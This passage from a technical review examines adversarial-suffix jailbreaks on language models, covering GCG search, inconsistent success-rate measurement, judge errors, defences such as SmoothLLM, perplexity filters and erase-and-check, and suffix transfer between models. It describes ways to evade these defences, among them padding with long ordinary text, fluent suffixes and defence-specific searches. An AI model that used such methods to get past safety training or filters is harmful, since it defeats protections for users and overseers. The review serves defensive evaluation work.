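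To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much attack computation, $A$, was needed to keep the success rate at 2% as the computation spent on adversarial training, $D$, increased. On logarithmic scales the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means that

$$A\propto D^{s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their compute. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much compute as before ($2^{0.5}$).

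But the line was higher for larger models. If it keeps rising as models grow and receive more training, attacks could eventually need more compute than defence. This extrapolates from classifiers, most of them much smaller than today's leading models. It also assumes a new search for each text, whereas an attacker could find a universal suffix in one search and use it on many prompts.

### Why published rates disagree

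Published results vary widely, even for the same model and set of requests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, list five success rates that different papers have reported for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. In their own tests, GCG did little better than the plain request on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the published rates differ because the search is random, but they did not test this.

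Zou and colleagues report the highest figure, which is the rate for one universal suffix on the requests used to find it. For a researcher who makes a separate suffix for each request, the comparable figure is the 56% that Zou and colleagues report for separate suffixes. Using that figure removes much of the apparent disagreement.

Random seeds, the starting values that determine a program's random choices, matter most for universal suffixes. One unlucky search then lowers the result for every request. With separate suffixes, good and bad luck largely cancel out. If each of 100 independent searches has a 50% chance of success, the standard deviation of the overall rate is

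$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points, and any other chance of success gives a smaller value. Two runs of the whole test would differ by more than 14 points only about one time in twenty. Chance alone could not plausibly produce both 56% and 23.7% in tests of this kind.

Differences in the search itself can have larger effects. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis stopped a search after a number of steps without improvement, and they think this may have slightly reduced GCG's success. GCG's loss can rise before it falls further, so stopping early can end a search that would have succeeded later. Other testers run fewer steps than the 500 Zou and colleagues used.

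The chat template also affects the results. *AdversariaLLM* corrected template and tokenization errors, which raised GCG's success by up to 28% on some models. The system message probably matters too, since Arditi and colleagues found that removing Llama-2's refusal direction was a much less effective attack when the model had its default system message.

The limit on response length can change the same attack's measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that it moved success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. If the software always picks the most probable token, a longer limit only adds text to the end of the same response. The added text may include a refusal phrase but cannot remove an earlier one, so a longer limit can only lower the success rate under this kind of judge. Under a judge that looks for harmful content, it may raise the rate.

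The choice of judge can matter more than any of these. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. They looked for refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and had the model Qwen3-30B grade the answers according to StrongREJECT's instructions. Under these instructions, the judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores

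$$\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5. An answer rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5, so it fails. The table gives GCG's success rates, with the rates for the plain requests in brackets.

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% (0%) | 90% (30%) | 74% (8%) |
| Trained classifier | 4% (0%) | 36% (4%) | 24% (0%) |
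| Qwen3-30B | 18% (0%) | 34% (24%) | 28% (0%) |

GCG raises the measured attack success rate on Vicuna by 60 points when replies are judged by refusal phrases, but by only 10 when Qwen3-30B is the judge. The three models rank in the same order under every judge, so comparing models seems safer than quoting one model's rate. The ranking of attacks depends more on the judge. Translating requests into languages with little training data was the most successful of eight attacks when judged by refusal phrases, at 96.0%, and the least successful when judged by Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. Many of Vicuna's replies had only translated the request back into English.

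### How judges go wrong

Searching responses for refusal phrases takes little compute and is repeatable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 phrases, based on the method of Zou and colleagues, and counts any response that contains none of them as a successful attack. The list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "illegal", "OpenAI", "Hello!" and "As an". The test therefore counts a response as a refusal if it uses one of these phrases for any other reason, and it also counts an empty or meaningless reply as a successful attack.

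Punctuation can distort the result. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with several kinds of jailbreak, though not with searched suffixes. Their list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so their program missed refusals such as "I can’t" written with a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 successes it recorded were refusals of this kind, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. That model appeared much weaker than Llama-3-8B, with an attack success rate of 40.8% against 16.8%, but a language model acting as judge put the rates at 18.4% and 17.2%. Niloy and Rahaman had not checked the language model's judgments against human labels, but removing the 49 mistakes alone would reduce Llama-3.1-8B's rate to about 21%.

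Trained classifiers and chat models usually agree with people more often. The table compares judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, one from each benchmark.

| Judge | Agreement with people, HarmBench set | Agreement with people, JailbreakBench set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 90.3% |
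| Llama-3-70B | | 90.7% |

The HarmBench classifier did much better on HarmBench's own responses. Mazeika and colleagues had used those responses to refine the classifier's instructions, which may have inflated its score. The JailbreakBench set also includes 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and these caused many of the classifier's errors. Even Chao and colleagues' three expert labellers agreed only about 95% of the time.

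Overall agreement does not show which way a judge errs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured precision and recall on 596 labelled responses from HarmBench. Precision is the share of responses the judge calls harmful that really are, and recall is the share of harmful responses that it catches. Together they determine the success rate that a judge will report:

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

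About 45% of the responses were harmful according to the human labels. The last column applies the formula to this figure.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same 596 responses could therefore support a claim of 53% or 3%. The three chat models missed many harmful responses, but these models are small, and Gao did not try to improve their instructions. Llama-3-70B missed only 5.5% of the harmful responses in Chao and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 missed 9.1%. Gao's advice to prefer a trained classifier may be right for small chat models, but those results do not support it as a general rule.

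Gao also tested whether harmless additions to a response could fool the judges. Putting a sentence of refusal before the unchanged harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts and 0.4% of the classifier's. This matters for suffix tests because models sometimes refuse and then comply anyway. But when a GCG search added a suffix to each of 30 responses that the classifier had confidently judged harmful, the classifier judged 21 of them harmless. The search used only 50 steps with 32 candidates each, a small fraction of the usual budget. Two people checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 were still harmful.

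To correct for false alarms, Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier on these 596 responses, where 53% becomes 44%. It can fail elsewhere, because precision depends on how many of the responses are harmful. The classifier's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a model never complied and the classifier made errors at the same rate, it would report a success rate of 16%, and Gao's correction would lower this only to 13%. A better estimate uses the false alarm rate, $f$:

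$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{\text{recall}-f}$$

With $f=0.16$ and a recall of 0.974, a reported rate of 20% would become about 5%.

Even this formula works only with error rates measured on the right kind of response. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the same classifier found no successes when Llama-2-7B-Chat received 200 plain requests, so it clearly does not flag 16% of ordinary refusals. Its mistakes probably come from more ambiguous responses, which an attack may make more or less common. To correct a rate, a tester needs people to label a sample of responses from the same test.

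### Repetition in AdvBench

Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 different behaviours among AdvBench's 500 or so requests, so success rates on AdvBench are less precise than they look. For a success rate near 50%, 500 independent requests would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If requests for the same behaviour always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 13 points.

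Repetition also weakens the evidence that a suffix is universal. Zou and colleagues tested their universal suffixes on new requests, but some of these were probably close variants of those used in the search. Success on such variants shows that a suffix works on new wording, but is weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of request. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the duplicates by using a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected for this purpose. With so few requests, however, each one changes the result by two percentage points.

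Many AdvBench requests also ask for information that is easy to find. One of HarmBench's creators searched Google for ten minutes for each of 20 AdvBench behaviours and found the information for half of them, but found it for none of 20 HarmBench behaviours that came with a passage of context. GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat also succeeded more often on behaviours with context (58%) than on self-contained requests (34.5%). A model can therefore have a low attack success rate on simple requests and still be weaker on the requests that matter more.

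### What a report has to state

A success rate is usable only if other testers can see how it was produced. Testers should report the number of runs and the result of each, the number of search steps and candidates, any early-stopping rule, and the suffix length. They should also state whether the suffix was universal and whether they tried it on new requests. Finally, they should name the judge and give its error rates on labelled responses from the same test.

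The attack success rate without a suffix should be measured with as many attempts per request as the rate with one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 100 times each, using a common setting that lets the answers vary. Half of the requests produced at least one answer that Qwen3-30B classified as harmful, though an informal check by hand found about 42%. GCG suffixes had succeeded on 18% of the same requests to the same model, with one response per request.

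Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request about half the time.

Here is how a tester might report results for the shop assistant that declines to write poems, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
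|---|---|
| Requests | 100 different requests for poems, 25 for the search and 75 for the test |
| Search | GCG, one universal suffix of 20 tokens, 500 steps, 512 candidates per step, no early stopping |
| Success rate in five runs | 57%, 61%, 33%, 60%, 59% |
| Success rate without a suffix | 4% |
| Success rate with random suffixes | 9%, the average for five strings of 20 tokens |
| Responses | The shop's usual system message and template, one response per prompt, up to 512 tokens, most probable token each time |
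| Judge | A named version of a classifier, which caught 96 of 100 poems and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 refusals |

The average over the five runs is 54%, so the suffix adds 50 percentage points. Random text accounts for 5 of those points and the search for the other 45. A tester who ran the search only once might have reported 33%.

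## What happens when the suffix is altered or filtered

A few random character changes are usually enough to stop a GCG suffix from working. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) made suffixes for AdvBench requests with the usual 500 steps and batches of 512. The suffixes averaged about 100 characters and succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 51% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or about ten characters, reduced the success rate to below 1%. Overwriting a block of neighbouring characters of that size also reduced it to below 1%, and a caption in the paper gives the same figure for replacing characters at scattered positions.

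### Why small changes break the string

A typing error can change several tokens at once. In the hotel example, the search kept "table salut" because those two tokens together made "Bonjour" more likely. If someone types "table sakut", the tokenizer has no token for the second word and splits it into pieces, perhaps "sak" and "ut". The search never tested those pieces, and its loss didn't measure whether a string still worked after a spelling mistake.

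Scattered errors damage more tokens than the same number of adjacent errors. In a suffix of 20 tokens with five characters each, replacing ten characters at random positions damages about eight tokens on average, while replacing ten adjacent characters damages about three.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured both kinds of change on Llama 2. For scattered replacements, they fitted this curve to the success rate after $k$ changed characters:

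$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

With ten characters changed, the curve gives a success rate of about 2%. Their curve for blocks gives about 10%, far above the rate of below 1% that Robey and colleagues reported. With no characters changed, the two curves should start at the same rate because the suffixes are the same. They start at 31% and 21%, so they are unreliable for very small changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential shape by supposing that only some characters are critical to the attack. If each change has a probability $p$ of altering a critical character, the attack survives $k$ changes with probability $(1-p)^k$. The constant at the end of the curve represents attacks that keep working however many characters change.

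Spelling mistakes disrupt ordinary sentences less, probably because the training text contains so many such mistakes. A suffix made of ordinary words should therefore be less fragile than one made of fragments.

Changing the text around a suffix might also stop it from working. GCG calculates every loss with one system message and chat template, so the suffix may depend on both. GCG did better in AdversariaLLM's tests once template and tokenization errors were corrected, but this does not show how often a finished suffix fails after a developer rewrites the system message.

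### SmoothLLM's vote

Robey and colleagues turned this fragility into a defence called SmoothLLM, which works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly alter a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defence does not know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Use a judge to decide which responses comply with a forbidden request.
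4. If more than half comply, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

With ten copies, an attack has to succeed on at least six. If it succeeds on each copy with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}p^{t}(1-p)^{10-t}$$

If the attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on each copy, it has a 0.6% chance of winning the vote, but at 60% per copy that chance rises to 63%. Voting therefore protects the model only if the changes usually break the suffix.

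In tests with scattered replacements, more than six copies kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. Two copies protected Vicuna much less. With 10% of the characters altered, GCG succeeded 19.1% of the time against insertions, 13.9% against scattered replacements and 39.8% against overwritten blocks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that altering 10% of a suffix cuts success below 1%. With two copies, the attack succeeds only if it works on both, so it must have worked on a single copy with insertions at least 19.1% of the time. For blocks, part of the explanation is that in a prompt of average length, about a third of them would miss the suffix entirely. The judge, which looked for refusal phrases, may also be part of the explanation. When Robey and colleagues altered many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and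 this kind of judge can count such a reply as a successful attack. Some of the replies still counted as successes may therefore be harmless.

SmoothLLM needs $N$ model responses for every prompt, though a GPU can generate several at once. On Vicuna, a prompt took about 3.6 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Finding one suffix with GCG took about 90 minutes on the same kind of GPU.

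The loss of answer quality is a bigger problem. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. Robey and colleagues highlight a score of 70.3% with 20 copies and altered blocks covering 5% of the characters. With ten copies and 5% of the characters replaced at scattered positions, the score was 62.1%. Guessing gives 50%, so at that setting the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

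They also propose a variant that avoids this loss on an instruction-following test. It treats a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy produces a forbidden answer, and otherwise returns the model's response to the original prompt. As described, this would release the harmful response whenever the changes broke the attack and the altered copies led to refusals. The reported success rates of 0% to 2% for GCG don't fit that rule, so the published description is probably incomplete.

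### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues also calculate the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. They assume that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least $k$ of its characters change and works otherwise. Whether the attack works then depends only on how many of the random changes fall in the suffix.

The example prompt has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, which is about the average in their Llama 2 tests. Replacing 5% of the characters changes eight in each copy. The table applies their formula to ten copies.

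| Changes needed to break the suffix ($k$) | Chance that one copy stops the attack | Chance that the vote stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | Almost 0% |

The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate value of $k$. A developer does not know this value for a suffix that an attacker has not yet written, and real suffixes have no sharp threshold.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the threshold with a probability. In their version, a copy with at least $k$ changed characters in the suffix still lets the attack succeed with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that one copy stops the attack is then at least

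$$(1-\varepsilon)\times \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the suffix})$$

A developer measures how the attack's success rate falls as more characters of the suffix change, chooses an acceptable rate $\varepsilon$, and finds the number of changed characters $k$ needed to reach it. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, an $\varepsilon$ of 5% requires a $k$ of 6. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original assumption that the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters change.

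This is more realistic, but the condition applies to each suffix separately, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from an average over many suffixes. Suppose the average is 5% and every copy has enough changed characters. If each suffix has a 5% chance of surviving on each copy, a majority vote over ten copies lets it through about three times in a million. If 5% of the suffixes always survive and the rest never do, the attack success rate stays at 5%, however many copies are used. A tester can tell these cases apart by altering each suffix many times and recording the results for each one separately.

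### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if a language model assigns its text too low a probability. The filter needs only one pass through that model, which can be much smaller than the one the filter protects.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts with suffixes from GCG searches. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except those that still had the row of exclamation marks from the start of the search. But among about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short phrases, code, mathematics and languages other than English often had high scores.

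A single spelling mistake can also raise a short text's perplexity enough for a filter to reject it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's tests was about 1,000, so a filter using it would reject the second sentence.

A classifier trained on both perplexity and prompt length reduced false alarms, because the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set. The published scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, all the attacks came from 67 requests and a search that starts with a 20-token suffix, so the classifier may have learned a narrow range of lengths. It also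 missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had ordinary perplexities.

Length affects perplexity directly, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a prompt. For a request of $n_r$ tokens and a suffix of $n_s$ tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL}=\frac{n_r\log \text{PPL}_r+n_s\log \text{PPL}_s}{n_r+n_s}$$

If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix has one of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 707. With a 380-token request of the same perplexity, the figure drops to about 65. An attacker could therefore hide a strange suffix behind a long stretch of ordinary text.

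*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* addresses this with a second filter that scores ten tokens at a time and rejects the prompt if any window scores too high. The study set each filter's threshold at the highest score for any plain AdvBench request. Across five models, the windowed filter stopped every GCG prompt. The ordinary filter stopped every one on four models and let through 1% on the fifth. But the ordinary filter also rejected 6.3% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9% on average and 16% on Guanaco. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the ordinary filter would reject about 63 harmless prompts for every attack.

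The study's choice of thresholds probably caused some of these false alarms. AdvBench requests are short and cleanly written, so their highest perplexity may be well below that of many real messages. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared queries from real users with 128 fingerprints produced by a GCG-based method. Fingerprints are secret prompts that let a developer recognise a copy of its model. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated the two groups almost perfectly.

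A filter can also score tokens individually, as in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. This avoids the averaging problem and can show which part of a prompt looks suspicious. The system can also do something milder than reject a suspicious prompt, such as send it through another defence. A false alarm then makes the answer somewhat worse or slower instead of leaving the user without one.

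### Paraphrasing and re-tokenisation

Another approach is to rewrite every prompt before the model receives it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompt in at most 100 tokens, usually keeping the request and dropping the suffix.

The study also tested re-tokenisation, which keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. A tokenizer normally builds tokens by merging smaller pieces according to fixed rules. The defence skips some of these merges at random, so the model may receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". The table shows attack success rates with and without GCG suffixes. For re-tokenisation, the tokenizer skipped 40% of the merges.

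| Model | Original prompt, no suffix | Original prompt, suffix | Paraphrased, suffix | Re-tokenised, no suffix | Re-tokenised, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 11% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | | |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | | 73% | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could not make Alpaca safe, because Alpaca complied with nearly all the requests even without the suffix. Alpaca's compliance fell slightly because GPT-3.5 refused to paraphrase some prompts, so the attacker also has to get past the paraphrasing model's safety training.

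Rewriting prompts with GPT-3.5 lowered scores for ordinary answers by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit would make this version unsuitable for long documents. Every prompt also needs an extra response from another model, which adds cost and delay.

Re-tokenisation was much less effective. On Vicuna, the suffix still raised the success rate by 41 percentage points, compared with about 73 without the defence. Re-tokenisation also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because its safety training had included few requests split into tokens in unusual ways. Vicuna's score for ordinary answers fell from 54.4 to 47.6, and Guanaco's from 53.2 to 48.9. The defence also requires more computation because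 the model has to process more tokens.

Re-tokenisation changes many of a suffix's tokens without changing its characters, yet about half of the attacks still succeeded. The exact tokens clearly matter, which helps explain why suffixes are fragile, but a suffix seems to keep some of its effect when the same text is split into different tokens.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, rely on the suffix's position at the end of the prompt instead of its appearance. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, removing up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

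Suppose the shop assistant has a filter that recognises requests for poems, and a customer adds a 12-token suffix to "Write a short poem about a teapot." The suffix may fool the filter at first. After 12 deletions, however, only the original request is left, and the filter recognises it. The same reasoning applies to any suffix of up to $d$ tokens, however the attacker found it:

$$\text{share rejected with a suffix}\;\ge\;\text{share the filter recognises without one}$$

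A tester can therefore establish the guarantee without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues guarantee that at least 92% of AdvBench requests are rejected. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the purpose, recognised all 120 of its test requests. This second result is probably too optimistic, because they trained and tuned the classifier on the other 400 AdvBench requests. AdvBench is so repetitive that many test requests probably closely resembled some of those 400.

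When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT directly, 12-token suffixes were enough to make the classifier label every harmful prompt safe. Erase-and-check would still reject those prompts, because its deletions produce a version without the suffix.

With up to 20 deletions, the method accepted 97% of harmless prompts when Llama 2 was the filter and 98% when DistilBERT was. The answers to accepted prompts do not change, since the model receives the original text.

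The main drawback is that the filter runs up to 21 times instead of once. The number of runs grows quickly if the attacker can put text anywhere in the prompt. A 40-token prompt has 610 possible deletions of a single block of up to 20 tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens, it has about 4.6 million possible deletions of up to six tokens. With DistilBERT, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30.

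Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less computation but lose the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. After nine deletions, it caught more than 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than $d$ tokens or requests that the filter would miss even without a suffix. It also has a small gap when the attacker sends text instead of tokens, because the tokenizer may merge the end of the request with the start of the suffix. Deleting whole tokens then cannot restore the exact request, although a good filter would probably still flag one of the versions close to it.

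### Readable suffixes and other replies

Attackers can replace strange strings with more natural ones. BEAST, one of the search methods that Howe and colleagues tested, builds a suffix one token at a time. At each step, it extends several partial suffixes with tokens that are likely under a language model, then keeps the extensions that best serve the attack. Choosing likely tokens keeps the suffix's perplexity low.

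Howe and colleagues measured perplexity in ten-token windows of 21 texts, before and after BEAST added a suffix. The highest window perplexity rose in only two texts, and the average rose in nine. They conclude that a perplexity filter is not practical by itself. Most of the original texts already contained a window with a perplexity of over a million, so a filter strict enough to catch the suffixes would have rejected many of the original texts too.

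Many later attacks aim for fluent text. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), perplexity filters are now so well established that low perplexity is effectively a requirement for an attack. A filter's success against ordinary GCG strings is therefore only weak evidence that it will stop newer attacks.

A search can also favour strings that get through a particular defence. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, suffixes from redesigned searches almost always passed the ordinary perplexity filter, but only 17% to 32% passed the windowed one. The paper's attack on paraphrasing worked when the attacker had the paraphrasing model's weights. Robey and colleagues found that suffixes designed for SmoothLLM did no better against it than ordinary ones, but their search used an approximation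 of the defence, and a better search might do better. Such failures show only what the searches of the time could achieve, so testers need attacks designed for each defence.

Comparing GCG with attacks that depend on meaning shows which weaknesses are specific to GCG. In one such attack, PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a request to make another model comply. The table gives the average success rates Robey and colleagues report for GCG and PAIR on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using JailbreakBench requests.

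| Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.75% | 53% |
| Deleting words that are not in a dictionary | 3.75% | 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5% | 35.75% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.75% | 21.25% |

Deleting words that are not in a dictionary stopped most GCG attacks but had no effect on PAIR. The perplexity filter's average against PAIR is misleading, because nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 15%. On Vicuna it fell only from 82% to 81%. SmoothLLM helped more, but PAIR still succeeded on 47% of requests to Vicuna. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's as more characters were changed, and levelled off at a higher rate.

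GCG strings have high perplexity and are sensitive to spelling changes because the search that produces them selects for neither fluency nor tolerance of errors. An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" is also a suffix, but it has ordinary perplexity and should still work with a typo. It may also survive paraphrasing, because it has a meaning that a paraphrase can keep.

Every suffix leaves the original request intact in front of it. Erase-and-check relies only on this fact, so its guarantee covers any suffix up to the chosen length, including GCG strings, BEAST suffixes and plain English sentences. It does not cover PAIR, which rewrites the request itself and so leaves no original for the deletions to uncover.

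## Whether a suffix found on one model works on another

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can search for a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Zou and colleagues tried this on five commercial models in 2023, using 388 requests not used in the search. They found three suffixes, two using a pair of Vicuna models and one using two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. They also joined all three into one suffix.

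| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these attempts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes or the joined suffix worked. Extra attempts raise the rate even when no single suffix is strong, as with repeated draws of random suffixes. If the suffixes succeeded independently, the three rates in the upper rows would combine to 65% for GPT-4, even without the weaker Vicuna suffix. The reported rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes must often have succeeded on the same requests. For PaLM-2, the same calculation gives 63%, close to the reported 66.0%. PaLM-2 also had eight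 chances to comply with each prompt, or up to 32 per request.

Including Guanaco in the search seems to have made suffixes much more effective on Claude 1 and slightly less effective on GPT-4. But only one search included Guanaco, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The 2.1% on Claude 2 amounts to eight requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in the chat interface was rejecting some prompts before they reached the model, so the filter may partly explain the low rate.

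During the first half of the search on four models, the loss fell steeply and success on the commercial models rose. After that, the loss levelled off and success declined. Zou and colleagues see signs of overfitting, in which late changes to the suffix help only on the source models. They still used the suffix with the lowest loss for their main results, so an earlier one might have transferred better. An attacker can't tell from the loss alone when to stop and would need to test the suffix on another model during the search.

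### Transfer among open models

Meade and colleagues examined transfer much more widely, with 13 open models. They repeated the search on Vicuna-7B, on two Vicuna models, and on the set of four that included Guanaco, and found three suffixes for each. They then tested the suffixes on the same 25 AdvBench requests they had used in the search, so any failure had to come from the change of model.

Six of the 13 models had received safety training based on preferences between answers, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. On three of the six, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, the mean change in success rate was zero. None of these three complied with AdvBench requests without a suffix, so the nine suffixes, tried on 25 requests each, produced no answer that Llama Guard classified as harmful. Llama Guard matched human judgments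 on only about 70% of responses in the benchmark comparisons described earlier, so it may have missed some successes, but it would probably have detected some if they had been frequent.

The suffixes did better on some models without preference training, including Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. They also failed on one such model, OpenChat-3.5-7B.

Meade and colleagues then searched on the preference-trained models themselves, one at a time and in pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes from Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and suffixes from the 13B model failed on the 7B one. The failure of the 13B suffixes is weak evidence about transfer, because they raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points on average even on the model they were found on. The failure of the 7B suffixes is more surprising, because the search on that model worked better. In a separate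 test that checked responses for refusal phrases, three suffixes from the 7B model succeeded on an average of 50% of the requests used to find them.

The contrast between the two kinds of training also appears in models that share a base. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B on example conversations in three ways. One version learned from Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, another from a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples added, and the third from answers that a base model wrote by following a short list of rules. All three refused nearly every AdvBench request when no suffix was added. But GCG quickly found suffixes that worked on them, while Llama2-7B-Chat resisted for much longer. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to some fine-tuned models, such as the one trained with added safety examples. Almost no suffixes transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat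 from any of the 21 sets of source models.

Copying a robust model's refusals is therefore not enough to copy its robustness. Preference training may not explain the difference, because Llama2-7B-Chat also had far more safety training than the fine-tuned versions, and GPT-3.5 is one of the easiest models to attack with a transferred suffix despite having had preference training.

Meade and colleagues do not dispute Zou and colleagues' 2023 measurements. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found similar results on several open models, but little transfer to GPT-4. They also closely reproduced the results of the direct attack on Vicuna-7B. On Llama2-7B-Chat, their best of three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests and the average suffix on 38.0%, compared with 84% for Zou and colleagues' single suffix.

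They dispute the claim that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work across models, where "reliably" means in most runs of the search and "across models" means on most of the other models tested. They say explicitly that suffixes for the resistant models may exist. Each of their searches ran for at most 24 hours, and some had not produced a working suffix by then.

### From a small open model to commercial agents

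Hofer and colleagues also tested whether their prompt injections against agents transfer. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find 15 tokens to put on each side of the attacker's instruction, then tried the resulting injections on seven other models. Some injections were made for one task, and others, called universal, had to work on many.

| Model | Injections for one task | Universal injections |
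|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
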